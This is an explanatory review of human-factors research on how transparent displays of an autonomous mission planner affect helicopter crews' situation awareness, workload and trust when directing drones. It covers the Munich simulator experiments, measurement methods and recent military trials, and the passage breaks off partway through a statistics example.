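# Transparency in manned-unmanned teaming: how helicopter crews and drone operators are told what an autonomous mission planner is doing

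## How a helicopter crew directs uninhabited aircraft, and what transparency means

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), the crew of a military aircraft, often a helicopter, directs one or more uninhabited vehicles on a shared mission. The uninhabited aircraft (UAVs) fly ahead of the crewed one to look for threats, send back pictures, jam radars or, in recent American tests, attack. Software does much of the extra work by steering the UAVs, proposing routes and, in some research cockpits, stepping in when the crew appears to need help.

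People who command such software need to know what it is doing. In this research, transparency means how far an interface shows what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces, has run a long series of experiments on helicopter crews, in which it builds cockpit software and tests it with pilots in a simulator. Other researchers, mainly in the United States and Australia, have run related tests with people who supervise UAVs from the ground. All these researchers want to know whether people who see more of the software's workings understand the mission better and make better decisions, and how much attention the extra information takes.

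### Two seats and three UAVs

The Munich experiments centre on a transport helicopter with a crew of two. The pilot flying steers it, while the commander manages the overall mission, including the plan, the radio and about three reconnaissance UAVs. A typical mission is to pick up troops and land them elsewhere, crossing ground where there may be enemy air defences. The UAVs fly ahead along the route and over the landing site, and the commander studies their sensor data before the helicopter follows.

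Each UAV adds work for the commander, who has to give it a task, check that it is doing the task, look at what its camera finds, and reconsider the plan when a finding disrupts it. Maiwald, Rauschert and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Cockpit Crew Excess Task Load in Military Manned-Unmanned Teaming Missions*, an early paper from the Munich group, called the demands on such a crew "extreme" because the crew also has to complete its own military flight. Rossetti (2020), in *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, an overview from a NATO-accredited air power centre, also worried that UAVs may improve a crew's awareness of the battlefield at the expense of its awareness of its own flying. A commander absorbed in video from thirty kilometres ahead is no longer helping to watch for power lines in front of the helicopter.

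The crew may even shrink to one person. In May 2025, Tizian Drießen and Schulte presented a concept for single-seat tactical helicopters in manned-unmanned teaming at a conference in Abu Dhabi. The paper is subtitled "An Operational Pilot's Perspective" in *Publikationen*, the list of the group's papers at Universität der Bundeswehr München. The pilot would also direct the UAVs, and nobody else aboard could catch a planning error while the pilot was looking outside. A display that suits a commander with free hands might be useless to that pilot.

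### What armed forces had flown by 2026

Helicopter crews already do a simpler version of this. According to the U.S. Army, pilots of its AH-64E Apache attack helicopter can control the flight path and payload (the camera and other equipment) of the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a large UAV. *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes the data link they use, a unit above the rotor with a range of more than 50 kilometres.

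Armies describe a crew's control over a UAV with a scale of five levels of interoperability, which comes from a NATO standard, STANAG 4586.

| Level | What the crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the UAV's data indirectly, by way of another station |
| 2 | Receive pictures and other sensor data straight from the UAV |
| 3 | Control the payload, for instance by pointing the camera |
| 4 | Control the flight path as well, but not launch and recovery |
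| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

The Apache's link to the Gray Eagle reaches level 4, so somebody on the ground still launches and lands the UAV. The scale measures the crew's authority over the UAV but does not measure how much the UAV does by itself. A pilot who steers a UAV from point to point and a pilot who gives it an area to search and turns to other work may both be at level 4. Newer technical standards have begun to cover that difference. The U.S. Army (2026) maintains a set of interface profiles, still using STANAG 4586, that includes collaborative and autonomous behaviours and lets one station handle several aircraft at once. Its older set covers the UAVs of roughly 2006 to 2024.

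The Army's main project in this field in 2026 concerned "launched effects", which *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems* (Skelley, 2026) defines as small autonomous or semi-autonomous air vehicles that can carry equipment for reconnaissance, electronic warfare or strikes. A helicopter fires them forward from a launcher that the Army has designed for both the Apache and the UH-60 Black Hawk. An Apache launched one type, the Altius 700, on 26 February 2026, less than six months after the Army had set the requirement (Daniels, 2026, *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*). According to Army Recognition, a trade publication, this changes the helicopter's role. Apache crews could already direct UAVs, but the helicopter itself remained at the centre of every engagement; now it can send sensors, decoys and weapons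 well ahead of itself.

In July 2026 the Army tried the combination at Fort Irwin in California. Ballew (2026) wrote in *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* that two launched effects found, identified and reported a threat, and a third, which was armed, struck it. Cenciotti (2026) reported in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* that a Black Hawk crew at the same event used an Altius 700 that found its target autonomously, passed the data to the rest of the formation and attacked. Skelley said the Army aimed to field a first capability in late 2026, and Ballew wrote that the Army could use the launcher and its cockpit controls as early as fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

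European trials have been more modest, but they show the problem of crew workload more clearly. In 2018 an operator sitting in an Airbus H145M helicopter piloted a Schiebel S-100, a small uninhabited helicopter, according to AIN's *European Rotorcraft Makers Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2018). That operator was an extra member of the crew, and Mark Henning, an Airbus manager, told Just Helicopters that doing without one would require artificial intelligence in the crewed helicopter to reduce the crew's workload. German flight trials that summer had a similar arrangement, in which an army test pilot commanded the mission while someone in a passenger seat controlled the uninhabited helicopter.

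By 2026 at least one demonstration no longer used the extra operator. Airbus (2026) reported in February that a Singaporean H225M had received live data from a Flexrotor, a small UAV. Airbus (2026) also announced that in May, off Rota in Spain, a pilot in a Spanish Navy H135 used a tablet to manage a Flexrotor and a UAV of another make while the two UAVs followed a speedboat in a staged chase. These are announcements by a manufacturer and an army about their own equipment. Neither Ballew nor Airbus reports measures of how hard the crews worked or how well they understood what the UAVs were doing. Those measures come from the simulator studies.

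### Giving a task instead of steering

Nobody can steer three UAVs by hand while running a mission. The Munich group therefore uses task-based guidance, in which the commander chooses a UAV and gives it a task, such as scouting a route, and a place to do it. Software aboard the UAV, called an agent, breaks the task into steps: fly to the start of the route, follow it at a suitable height, keep the sensor on the ground ahead, and report what it finds. The agent then shows the plan to the commander, who checks and approves it, and the UAV carries it out without further steering.

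With this method, one person in a two-seat helicopter commanded three UAVs during a transport mission in the Munich simulator. Reconnaissance UAVs of the time needed several operators each.

A task is a short order that leaves details open. "Scout the route" does not specify how wide a strip to search, or whether to break off the search when the sensor picks up a vehicle. The software fills in these details, and a commander who does not know how it did so may assume the route is clear when the UAV has searched only half of it.

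The agent aboard the UAV acts when the commander gives it a task. The Munich cockpit can also contain an associate system, software that acts like an extra crew member. It monitors the mission and the crew's behaviour to determine when and how strongly to help. If the commander overlooks something urgent, the system may draw attention to it. If that fails, or if the commander has too much to do, the system may simplify the job or take it over. These steps, which the software takes on its own initiative, are called interventions. Maiwald and colleagues used the term "dual-mode" automation for a design that combines the agent, which acts on command, with the associate system.

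The distinction matters for transparency because it affects what the commander needs to find out. The UAV's agent acts on an order the commander knows, so the commander has to find out how the software has interpreted it. An associate intervenes without an order, so the commander may first have to work out why something has changed, possibly at the busiest moment of the flight. A mission planning agent, which proposes helicopter routes and UAV tasks, can raise both problems because it may produce a plan at the commander's request or suggest a change without being asked.

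### Awareness in the head, disclosure on the screen

A display should support what aviation psychologists call situation awareness (SA). The usual definition, which Mica Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels. The first is perception, such as the commander noticing a vehicle beside the route. The second is comprehension, which means understanding what has been noticed, for instance that the vehicle carries missiles and that the route passes within their range. The third is projection, which means foreseeing what comes next, such as where the helicopter will be when the missiles can reach it.

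The levels build on one another, but a person can fail at any of them. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes two opposite ways of failing. A person who thinks only about the goal may not notice that the surroundings have changed, while one who fixates on the details of the surroundings may lose sight of the goal, which is called attentional tunnelling.

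In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's scheme into a guide for designers, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT model. It sorts what an agent discloses about itself into three levels:

- Level 1, state and intention: what the agent is doing now, its goals and its plan.
- Level 2, reasoning: why it chose this plan, including the conditions and limits that it took into account.
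- Level 3, projection: what it predicts will happen if the plan goes ahead.

The model also draws on an older way of building software agents, in which a program has explicit beliefs about the world, along with goals and plans for reaching them. Such a program has specific information to disclose at each level.

Boyce and colleagues put uncertainty in Level 3 of the scheme, together with the predictions. Later experimenters treated it as a separate ingredient so that they could compare a display that gave predictions with one that also showed how uncertain those predictions were.

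The SAT levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's because the numbering matches. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what a screen shows, which a commander may have no time to read. Comprehension, in Endsley's sense, is understanding what events in the world mean, while the reasoning shown under the SAT model is the software's and may be mistaken. If the planner's data are wrong, a commander can understand perfectly why it chose a route and still be wrong about the enemy.

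### One detour at three levels

An invented example shows what each level adds. A helicopter carrying troops is flying at 200 kilometres an hour towards a landing site. It is due there at 14:20 and must arrive by 14:25. One of its UAVs detects a missile launcher two kilometres off the planned route, and the planner proposes a detour.

A display limited to state and intention shows the launcher on the map, the old route, the new route in another colour, and a note that the UAV will now scout the detour. The commander can see what the planner proposes and whether the new route crosses ground the crew already knows is dangerous, but has to work out without help from the display whether the detour is necessary or good.

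With reasoning added, the display also shows a circle around the launcher with a five-kilometre radius, the range the planner has used for this type of missile. The old route runs through the circle for about nine kilometres, or nearly three minutes of flight. The detour stays six kilometres from the launcher. A note explains that the planner ruled out a shorter way round on the other side because no UAV has scouted it. If a radio message ten minutes ago reported that friendly artillery had destroyed the launcher, the commander can see that the reason for the detour no longer holds. On the plainer display, the new route would still have looked reasonable.

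Projection adds the consequences. The detour adds ten kilometres and three minutes, so the helicopter will land at 14:23 with two minutes to spare. That may be acceptable, but it may not be if the commander knows that the next group's pick-up depends on an early landing.

The UAV detected the launcher only once, from far away, and its estimate of the launcher's position could be wrong by a kilometre and a half. The detour clears the missiles' range by only one kilometre, so a route that looked safe may be within reach. The commander might send the UAV back for a second look or ask for a wider detour. Adding five kilometres to the detour would take another minute and a half and leave thirty seconds to spare.

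This example was constructed so that every layer is useful. In the air, each layer also takes time to read, and at this speed the helicopter covers more than three kilometres a minute. Often the detour will be right and the commander would have accepted it immediately without the reasons. Only an experiment can show whether the reasons help often enough to justify the time spent reading them. In one later test, US Army aviators reported a higher workload with a transparent display.

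### How the experiments measure the effect

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures what a commander is aware of during a simulated flight. At moments the crew cannot predict, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank. The commander then answers a few questions, such as which UAV is over the landing site, which part of the route lies within range of the launcher, and which UAV will finish its task first. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's records.

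SAGAT tests what people know about the situation, so they can't raise their scores by overstating their awareness. But because the screens are blank during the questions, it also rewards memory. A commander who knows where to find the UAVs' fuel on the display doesn't need to memorize the figures, yet loses marks for not recalling them. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on, ask questions while the mission continues, and time the answers.

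Asking people to rate their own awareness is cheaper and does not interrupt the flight. One widely used questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, combines three ratings: how well participants understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D), and how much attention they had to give (S, for supply). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

Suppose a commander rates understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5 on scales from one to seven, which gives a score of 8. In a busier mission, the commander gives the same ratings for understanding and supply but rates demand 6, and the score drops to 5. The score fell because the work felt harder, even though the commander's understanding was the same.

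That is one reason why felt and measured awareness can differ. A more basic one is that people cannot take into account what they failed to notice. A commander who never saw the launcher is unaware of the gap and may honestly report a clear picture. Explanations can widen the difference, since a fluent reason makes people feel they understand, whether or not anyone has checked it. But a commander who learns from an explanation that the launcher's position is doubtful knows more than before and may well feel less sure. The two measures may also cover different things. A planner's reasons for a detour, for example, will not help anyone answer a question about a UAV's fuel.

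Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that current tasks take up. The standard measure is also a self-rating, NASA's Task Load Index. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the index combines these ratings into one score. Most participants fill it in after the mission, so a short overload in the middle can be hidden by an acceptable overall score.

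Researchers can check all these ratings against behaviour by recording how long a commander takes to answer a proposal and how often the answer is right. Response time is hard to interpret by itself, since a slow answer may come from careful checking or from confusion, and a fast one from a clear display or from a habit of pressing "accept". Accuracy can also mislead, because if eight of a planner's ten proposals are good, a commander who accepts everything without looking is right eight times out of ten. A fair test has to count answers to the two bad proposals separately, since those show whether the display has helped. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting an agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

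Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or that they are wary of it. Many studies adapt a set of statements that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Boyce and colleagues cite earlier research recommending that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

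An early test of the SAT model by Boyce and colleagues shows how these measures can diverge. Forty-five college students watched a display of a simulated uninhabited ground vehicle travelling with an infantry squad and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw the terrain features that helped or hindered the vehicle, which represented its reasoning. The third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The researchers had predicted that each added level would improve awareness and increase workload. Awareness and workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but trust rose during the session only among those who saw status and reasoning without projections. The workload result is a poor guide to a cockpit, where the commander has a mission to run, because the students had nothing to fly and the vehicle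 followed a fixed path that they could not change.

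## A mission planner that proposes routes and tasks to the crew

While the commander in the Munich simulator draws the helicopter's route and gives the three unarmed UAVs their reconnaissance tasks, the mission planning agent (the planner, for short) monitors the plan as it develops and proposes additions and corrections. Researchers call this mixed-initiative planning because either the human or the agent may start, change or correct part of the plan.

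An algorithm could produce the whole plan by itself in reasonable time. The Munich group decided against this because a commander who had no part in making the plan may not know it well enough to notice when it no longer fits the situation. Such a commander may also trust the plan too readily and end up simply carrying it out. A planner that only makes proposals leaves the decision with the commander, provided the commander has the time and information to decide.

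### From the objective to a magenta line

The commander first enters the mission objective, such as moving troops from a pick-up point to a landing zone. The planner cannot change this objective, but it can work towards it using the route planning software and the agents aboard the UAVs, as the commander can.

The planner then works out which tasks the mission needs. It uses a domain model, which describes what the helicopter and the UAVs can do and under what conditions. The researchers built the model with the help of German military pilots and wrote it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true afterwards. In simplified form, the helicopter can land troops only where there is a known safe landing point, a UAV finds such a point by searching the landing zone, and the UAV can search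 the zone only after flying there. The planner looks for a chain of such actions that leads from the present situation to the objective. The chain also reveals gaps in the commander's own plan. If the commander has planned the landing but no UAV is due to search the zone, a condition for landing will not be met, and the planner identifies the search as a missing task.

The chain does not specify which UAV does each task, or when. There are 729 ways to divide six tasks among three UAVs, and 20,160 if the order of each UAV's tasks also matters. The planner passes this problem to CPLEX, an optimisation program from IBM, which assigns and schedules the tasks. The planner accounts for each UAV's sensors, its speed in transit and its slower speed while scouting. Three UAVs usually cannot scout everything, so the planner also ranks the tasks. It gives low priority to scouting alternative routes,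 and high priority to finding a landing point and protecting the helicopter during approach, landing and departure, because the helicopter is most vulnerable then.

The planner compares its result with the plan the commander has made so far and shows the commander only what is worth raising. A text box on the map display describes the problem and, in most cases, a solution. The map shows the proposed route or task in magenta. The commander can reject the proposal, ignore it and carry on, or accept it, in which case the software changes the plan.

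The text box gives the commander a little of the planner's reasoning by showing the problem that prompted the proposal, such as a threat on the old route. This explains why the plan has to change, but not why the magenta detour is better than another way round.

### When the planner steps in

The researchers gave the planner four rules. It should intervene as little and as late as possible, leave as much work as possible to the commander, and prefer a small step to a large one. Waiting gives the commander a chance to solve the problem unaided, and a small step is easier to understand.

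The rules also draw on the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people rarely look for the best solution and instead stop at one that is good enough. What counts as good enough depends on how critical the situation is. The planner likewise aims for an adequate plan, and it suggests fewer improvements when the commander is busy or in danger. For example, it may suggest a slightly shorter route on a quiet stretch of the flight but not when a missile launcher has just appeared.

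To apply the rules, the software must estimate what the commander is doing. It tracks the commander's gaze and which controls the commander uses, and treats both as evidence of the current activity. If the commander already seems to be working on a threatened route, the planner can hold back its proposal.

This restraint spares the commander needless messages, but it makes the absence of a message hard to interpret. The planner may have detected no problem with the plan, detected one too small to mention, or inferred, perhaps wrongly, that the commander is dealing with the problem. Waiting also leaves the commander less time to check a proposal once it arrives.

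How much the planner proposes at once depends on its mode.

| Mode | Default use | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Planning on the ground before the flight | Corrects errors and otherwise leaves the plan alone |
| Incremental | Normal flight, including when a new threat appears | Also proposes additions, one step at a time |
| Extensive | A change of objective during the flight | Also proposes several steps together, for more than one aircraft |

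The associate system monitors the crew's workload and can override these defaults. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a case in which the system predicted an overload and had the planner propose a forgotten scouting task. Because the task was urgent, the system then accepted the proposal in the commander's place.

The modes reflect a trade-off that the group considers central to the design. Large proposals save the commander work, but they are harder to follow and may leave the commander knowing less about the plan. Suppose headquarters redirects the helicopter to a new landing zone. In incremental mode, the commander might approve a new route, then a UAV to search the zone, then another to scout the route. Each decision takes a moment but makes the commander look at one part of the plan. In extensive mode, the commander can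 approve all three with one button press. A commander who would object to the second UAV's task has to notice it in the larger package, then either reject the whole package or accept it and correct it afterwards.

### Five missions with four crews

The group tested the three modes in its helicopter simulator with four crews of two German military pilots. After two full days of training, the crews flew five transport missions over three days, in the same order for every crew. The missions lasted 31 to 71 minutes. Each began with planning on the ground and continued into hostile territory, where threats appeared without warning and the helicopter had to land at least once. The objective also changed during each flight, so every mission required all three modes.

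The published accounts of the campaign differ on the numbers of pilots and missions. One lists eight pilots, and another lists seven, one of whom served in two crews. Both give an average age of 50 and average flying experience of about 3,900 hours. One account reports six missions and the other reports five. The figures that follow come from the five-mission version, in which four crews made 20 flights.

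In 14 of the 20 planning sessions on the ground, the planner made no proposals. In the other six, the workload estimate rose and the planner switched to incremental mode. The commanders rejected or ignored every proposal it made. They said the interruptions were unnecessary and slowed them down. Most wanted to be left alone once they had started planning, although one would have liked a complete plan to start from.

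When a threat appeared on the route, the planner proposed a detour that stayed as close as possible to the old route. If the commander did not then assign a UAV to scout the detour, the planner proposed that about 30 seconds later. Commanders accepted 13 of 18 proposals. In three other cases they switched to an alternative route prepared earlier, and in two they drew a new one by hand. Some commanders would have preferred a single proposal containing both the detour and the UAV's new task.

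The planner used its extensive mode when the objective changed. In 19 of 20 cases, it proposed a new helicopter route together with UAV tasks for scouting that route and finding a landing point. Commanders accepted 18 of these proposals, rated them helpful and effective, and thought they were about the right size.

The pilots rated the planner's behaviour highly overall but said that it could be more transparent. Their main complaint was that several proposals were hard to understand, especially when a proposal concerned a place outside the part of the map on the screen. The pilots could not see the magenta marking then, and they felt that the message had interrupted their work. A commander examining a UAV's pictures of the landing zone, for instance, might have to leave them to find out what the planner was proposing 20 kilometres away.

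### What an accepted proposal shows

Commanders accepted none of the planner's proposals on the ground, 13 of 18 when a threat appeared, and 18 of 19 when the objective changed. The researchers take this as support for adapting the size of the proposals to the situation. The pilots' ratings also support adapting the proposals, which are more useful when time is short.

But the same pattern would appear if commanders under pressure checked less. The proposals they accepted most often were also the largest, and arrived when the planner's designers assumed workload would peak. Refusing was also harder then, because a commander who refused a plan for a new objective had to build another for the helicopter and the UAVs, whereas one who disliked a detour could fall back on a prepared route. Even a commander who has examined a mediocre proposal carefully may sensibly accept it in that position.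 The acceptance figures do not separate these explanations, because they do not distinguish good proposals from poor ones.

Rejections are no easier to interpret, because a commander may reject a proposal if it is bad, if a better solution is ready, or if its purpose is unclear. The last reason is plausible given the complaint about proposals outside the visible map.

The group had used a stricter arrangement in an earlier, much simpler experiment. Twenty-one cadets assigned three targets to a single UAV, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a proposal from the planner. Each cadet received one incorrect proposal and knew that such errors could occur, so they had a reason to check. With proposals, the average time fell from 15.3 to 10.1 seconds. Workload ratings fell from 32 to 23, just short of statistical significance. A person who expects errors can therefore still save time with a proposal,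 at least when the whole problem fits on one screen. The results do not show how many cadets caught the incorrect proposal.

The pilot campaign also had no comparison group working without the planner, because it was designed to explore when and how the software helped, not to test hypotheses. Brand and Schulte made the same choice when they tested the associate system with the same kind of pilots and missions, and their reasons apply equally to the planner. Such a complex simulation needs experienced military pilots and days of training, so the number of participants stays small, and dynamic missions never unfold the same way twice. The acceptance figures come from pilots who knew the job well and considered the missions realistic, but the figures cannot show what those pilots would have done without the planner.

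### Strenzke's planner and the soldiers who walked

In May 2011, the Munich group tested a forerunner of the planner with eight German army aviators. Each aviator commanded three UAVs in two missions, one with help from the forerunner and one without. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019), a dissertation on the forerunner's design and evaluation, discusses the problem of acceptance in more detail.

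This earlier software estimated what the commander had in mind by planning the mission twice. Strenzke and Schulte explain in *The MMP* that one copy of the planner treated the tasks the commander had already entered as fixed and filled in the rest, producing an "assumed human plan". A second copy ignored the commander's tasks and planned from the mission order alone. Each plan received a single score that combined risks to the crew and the aircraft, departures from the mission order and the length of the flight paths. If the commander's version scored much worse than the planner's own, the commander might have made a mistake.

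In the experiments, the assistant mostly used the completed version of the commander's plan to find tasks that were missing or due to start. It used the comparison with its own plan only in special cases. A typical exchange began with a message that one of the UAVs needed another task. The commander could press a button to get a suggestion of a specific flight for that UAV, then press again to accept it. The suggestion came with no explanation of why the task was worth adding or which part of the mission required it. Strenzke considered this a weakness and expected explanations to make the commander's decisions quicker and better.

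The aviators accepted 14 of the assistant's 17 proposals and followed 55 of its 74 pieces of advice. The dissertation first presents these figures as a sign that the proposals were good. It later undermines that reading by citing Thomas Sheridan, an American researcher on human control of automated systems, who warned that an observer cannot tell whether someone accepts advice after judging it sound or simply follows it, for lack of time to think or from too much trust. Strenzke's observations give reason to take the warning seriously. Some aviators tended to accept even poor proposals, such as one that sent a UAV on a plain transit flight when it could have scouted the route on the way. Others turned down most proposals, including useful ones. Averaged over the group, these opposite habits could produce a respectable acceptance rate even if no one judged the proposals well.

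It is also hard to judge which proposals were good. Strenzke compared the two copies of the planner on 395 planning requests from the missions. The copy that ran without the commander's input found its first plan slightly sooner, in 12.8 seconds on average against 14.2. Its best plans were also much better by the planner's own measure of plan quality, so by that measure the aviators' contributions made the plans worse.

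The planner, however, accounted only for known threats, so it tended to send as many UAVs as possible along the main route. The aviators usually sent two along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route was blocked. The planner did not factor in that precaution when rating plans. An aviator could therefore be right to reject the plan it rated better, but a scoring system that treated the planner's plan as the correct answer would have counted the rejection as an error.

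Because of a gap in the domain model, the aviators sometimes saw a helicopter route with no pick-up or landing for the troops. The model allowed soldiers to reach their target on foot. The developers did not want the planner to use this option, so they penalized marching heavily and barred soldiers from crossing the front line on foot. This was enough for the first transport task of each mission. In two of the four missions, however, a second group of soldiers was already beyond the front line when the new order came. These soldiers could walk to their target, and the planner sometimes had them do so because it did not find a lower-penalty plan in time.

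They saw that the plan was faulty but did not know why. The plan was valid under the planner's model because the soldiers would eventually arrive. A note that the soldiers were to march would have exposed the misunderstanding at once and shown the commander that the rest of the plan might still be usable. The developers later limited how far soldiers could march.

The aviators thought advice about single tasks made more sense than complete new plans. On a scale from −3 to +3, the advice averaged +1.7 and the plans +0.3, although only four aviators rated the plans and their ratings varied widely. Some of the plans contained obvious detours. With assistance, the aviators felt less time pressure and better remembered what each UAV was doing and would do next, though their recall was also high without it. Neither overall workload nor the quality of the reconnaissance differed significantly with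 assistance.

To learn whether commanders really judge the advice, Strenzke suggested comparing the planner's proposals with the plans commanders had in mind. Future experiments could also include proposals with known flaws and measure how long commanders spend on good advice they accept, good advice they misunderstand and reject, and bad advice.

### When other units ask for a UAV

A later version of the Munich planner handles requests from others nearby who could use the helicopter's UAVs, such as a ground convoy or a forward air controller (a soldier who directs air strikes from the ground). Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, studied an arrangement in which these users send requests to the helicopter commander, who decides which UAV to lend and when. Lending a UAV delays other tasks, and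 the UAV may finish far from where the helicopter needs it next.

The planner works out ways to fit each request into the existing plan. It may present all the workable solutions without ranking them, or only the one it rates best. Commanders who dislike the single proposal can choose a different UAV or move the task to another point in the schedule, and the planner adjusts the rest of the plan.

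Ten military helicopter pilots each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes, with the helicopter's route already fixed. They handled requests by hand, with a set of alternatives, or with a single proposal. In each mission the researchers gave a SAGAT test, in which the pilots marked the positions of the three UAVs on an empty map and drew an area around each mark to show how uncertain they were. After each mission, the pilots rated the workload caused by the requests on a scale from 0 to 6.

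| Average result | By hand | Alternatives | Single proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload rating (0–6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in remembered UAV position | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Size of the uncertainty area drawn | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

When the pilots received a single proposal, they answered fastest and reported the lowest workload, but their position errors were a quarter larger than when they planned by hand. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution, and the reasons for it, when they have had to work it out or choose it themselves. The pilots also drew larger areas of uncertainty, so they seem to have noticed that they were less accurate.

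The evidence for these differences is weak. The paper first describes its results as not statistically significant, then calls the differences in position error and response time significant. With ten pilots and wide variation between individual results, it is safer to treat the differences as not significant. Some of the time saved may also have come from the display layout, because the controls for manual planning were further apart than the buttons in the planner's dialog.

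If the pattern is real, the set of alternatives looks better than its workload rating suggests. It saved about seven seconds per request compared with manual planning, and the pilots remembered the UAVs' positions just as well. A single proposal saved little more than another second, and the pilots remembered the positions less well. Pilots often switched back and forth between the alternatives, and each switch redrew the map. That extra work may explain why the alternatives felt harder, but it may also have kept the pilots informed. The experiment measured how quickly they answered but not whether they chose good solutions.

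The results don't necessarily conflict with Strenzke's finding that aviators knew more about their UAVs when they had help, because researchers asked about the UAVs' tasks in one experiment and their positions in the other. The help also differed. Strenzke's assistant mostly reminded commanders of single tasks missing from their own plans, whereas a single proposal from the later planner could assign the request and rearrange other tasks. That difference fits the rule that the planner should prefer small interventions, but no experiment described here varied only the size of a proposal.

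## The same planner with and without explanations

Unlike the tests described so far, an experiment by the Munich group varied how much the planner disclosed about itself. It gave people the same planner with a plainer display and with a more transparent one. *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (Schmitt, Roth and colleagues, 2018) first reported the experiment. Jessie Chen, who had led the work on the SAT model, was a co-author. The researchers were concerned that people who could not follow the planner's proposals might lose situation awareness and trust the planner less.

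Gunar Roth, Axel Schulte and Fabian Schmitt gave the main figures in a two-page abstract for Universität Duisburg-Essen's *8. Interdisziplinärer Workshop Kognitive Systeme* (2019). *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) covers both planning and the associate system's help in managing the helicopter. The three accounts describe the same approach and broadly the same results, so they count as one line of evidence rather than three experiments that confirm one another.

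There was little earlier work to build on. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, compared five experiments that varied an agent's transparency. Only one measured situation awareness, which rose when the display added reasoning and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty. None of the five found a clear effect on response time or reported workload.

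### What the transparent display added

The additions followed the three levels of the SAT model. At the first level, the display showed which intervention was under way and what the planner currently intended. At the second, it showed why the planner had chosen that intervention. At the third, it showed what the planner would do next and what it predicted would happen. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) add that the new symbols represented the events that justified an intervention, the projected outcomes and the uncertainties.

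In the earlier example of the missile launcher, the third level might also show that the planner will next suggest using a UAV to scout the detour. A commander who knows this can wait for the suggestion instead of assigning the task by hand. Neither the workshop abstract nor the review describes explanations of why the planner preferred one route to another, so the results may not apply to displays that include such explanations.

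### Four conditions

The researchers combined two levels of planning assistance, low and high, with two levels of transparency. The abstract does not contain details of how much the planner did at each level of assistance.

The study used repeated measures, meaning the same people worked under the different conditions. Each person's results under one condition can then be compared with their results under another, which matters when some people are much quicker or more attentive than others. But someone who uses the transparent display second may answer faster because they have practiced the task, so researchers usually vary the order from person to person. The abstract does not give the order.

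It also leaves out how many people took part and who they were. The 2018 paper's title includes "pilot situation awareness", but van de Merwe and colleagues list no helicopter pilots among the experts in the 17 studies they reviewed. Four studies used experts, who were nuclear plant operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two. The helicopter study must therefore be among the other 13, of which twelve used non-experts, typically students or local residents, and one did not describe its participants. Samples across all 17 studies ranged from 10 to 176 people.

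If the participants were not pilots, explanations may not help a real crew by the same amount. Novices may gain more from an explanation because they lack the experience to guess the reason for a detour. Pilots, however, may notice a weakness in a stated reason that a novice would miss.

The planner appears to have made some bad proposals. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, participants had to check whether each proposal was valid and find violations of constraints they had received beforehand. This was a stricter test than the campaign with German military pilots, where the acceptance figures did not separate good proposals from poor ones. But the abstract does not report what share of proposals was wrong, or how many of those participants caught with each display.

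### A large gain in awareness and a smaller one in speed

The researchers compared the two displays separately under low and high assistance. They calculated each person's change from one display to the other and used paired t-tests to check whether the average change was larger than chance would easily produce. The p-value is the probability of an average change at least that large if the display made no difference.

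| Effect of more transparency | Low assistance | High assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Higher (d = 1.617, p = .008) | Higher (d = 1.463, p = .008) |
| Response time | Shorter (d = 0.529, p = .003) | Shorter (d = 0.422, p = .036) |
| Accuracy of responses | No significant rise | No significant rise |
| Trust | No significant change | No significant change |
| Reported workload | No change | No change |

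Awareness rose at all three of Endsley's levels, and most at projection.

The d in the table is an effect size, which expresses a difference relative to how much people vary. Here, d is the difference between two averages divided by the average of the two standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. The following example uses invented response times, in seconds, for four people.

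| Person | Plainer display | Transparent display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| B | 16 | 13 | −3 |
| C | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| D | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Average | 18 | 15.5 | −2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 5.2 | |

Here d is 2.5 divided by 5.2, or about 0.5, close to the real result under low assistance. The gain is modest compared with the differences between people, since D is still slower with the transparent display than C was with the plainer one. But all four people became faster by a similar amount, so a paired t-test gives a p-value of .003 even though the group is very small.

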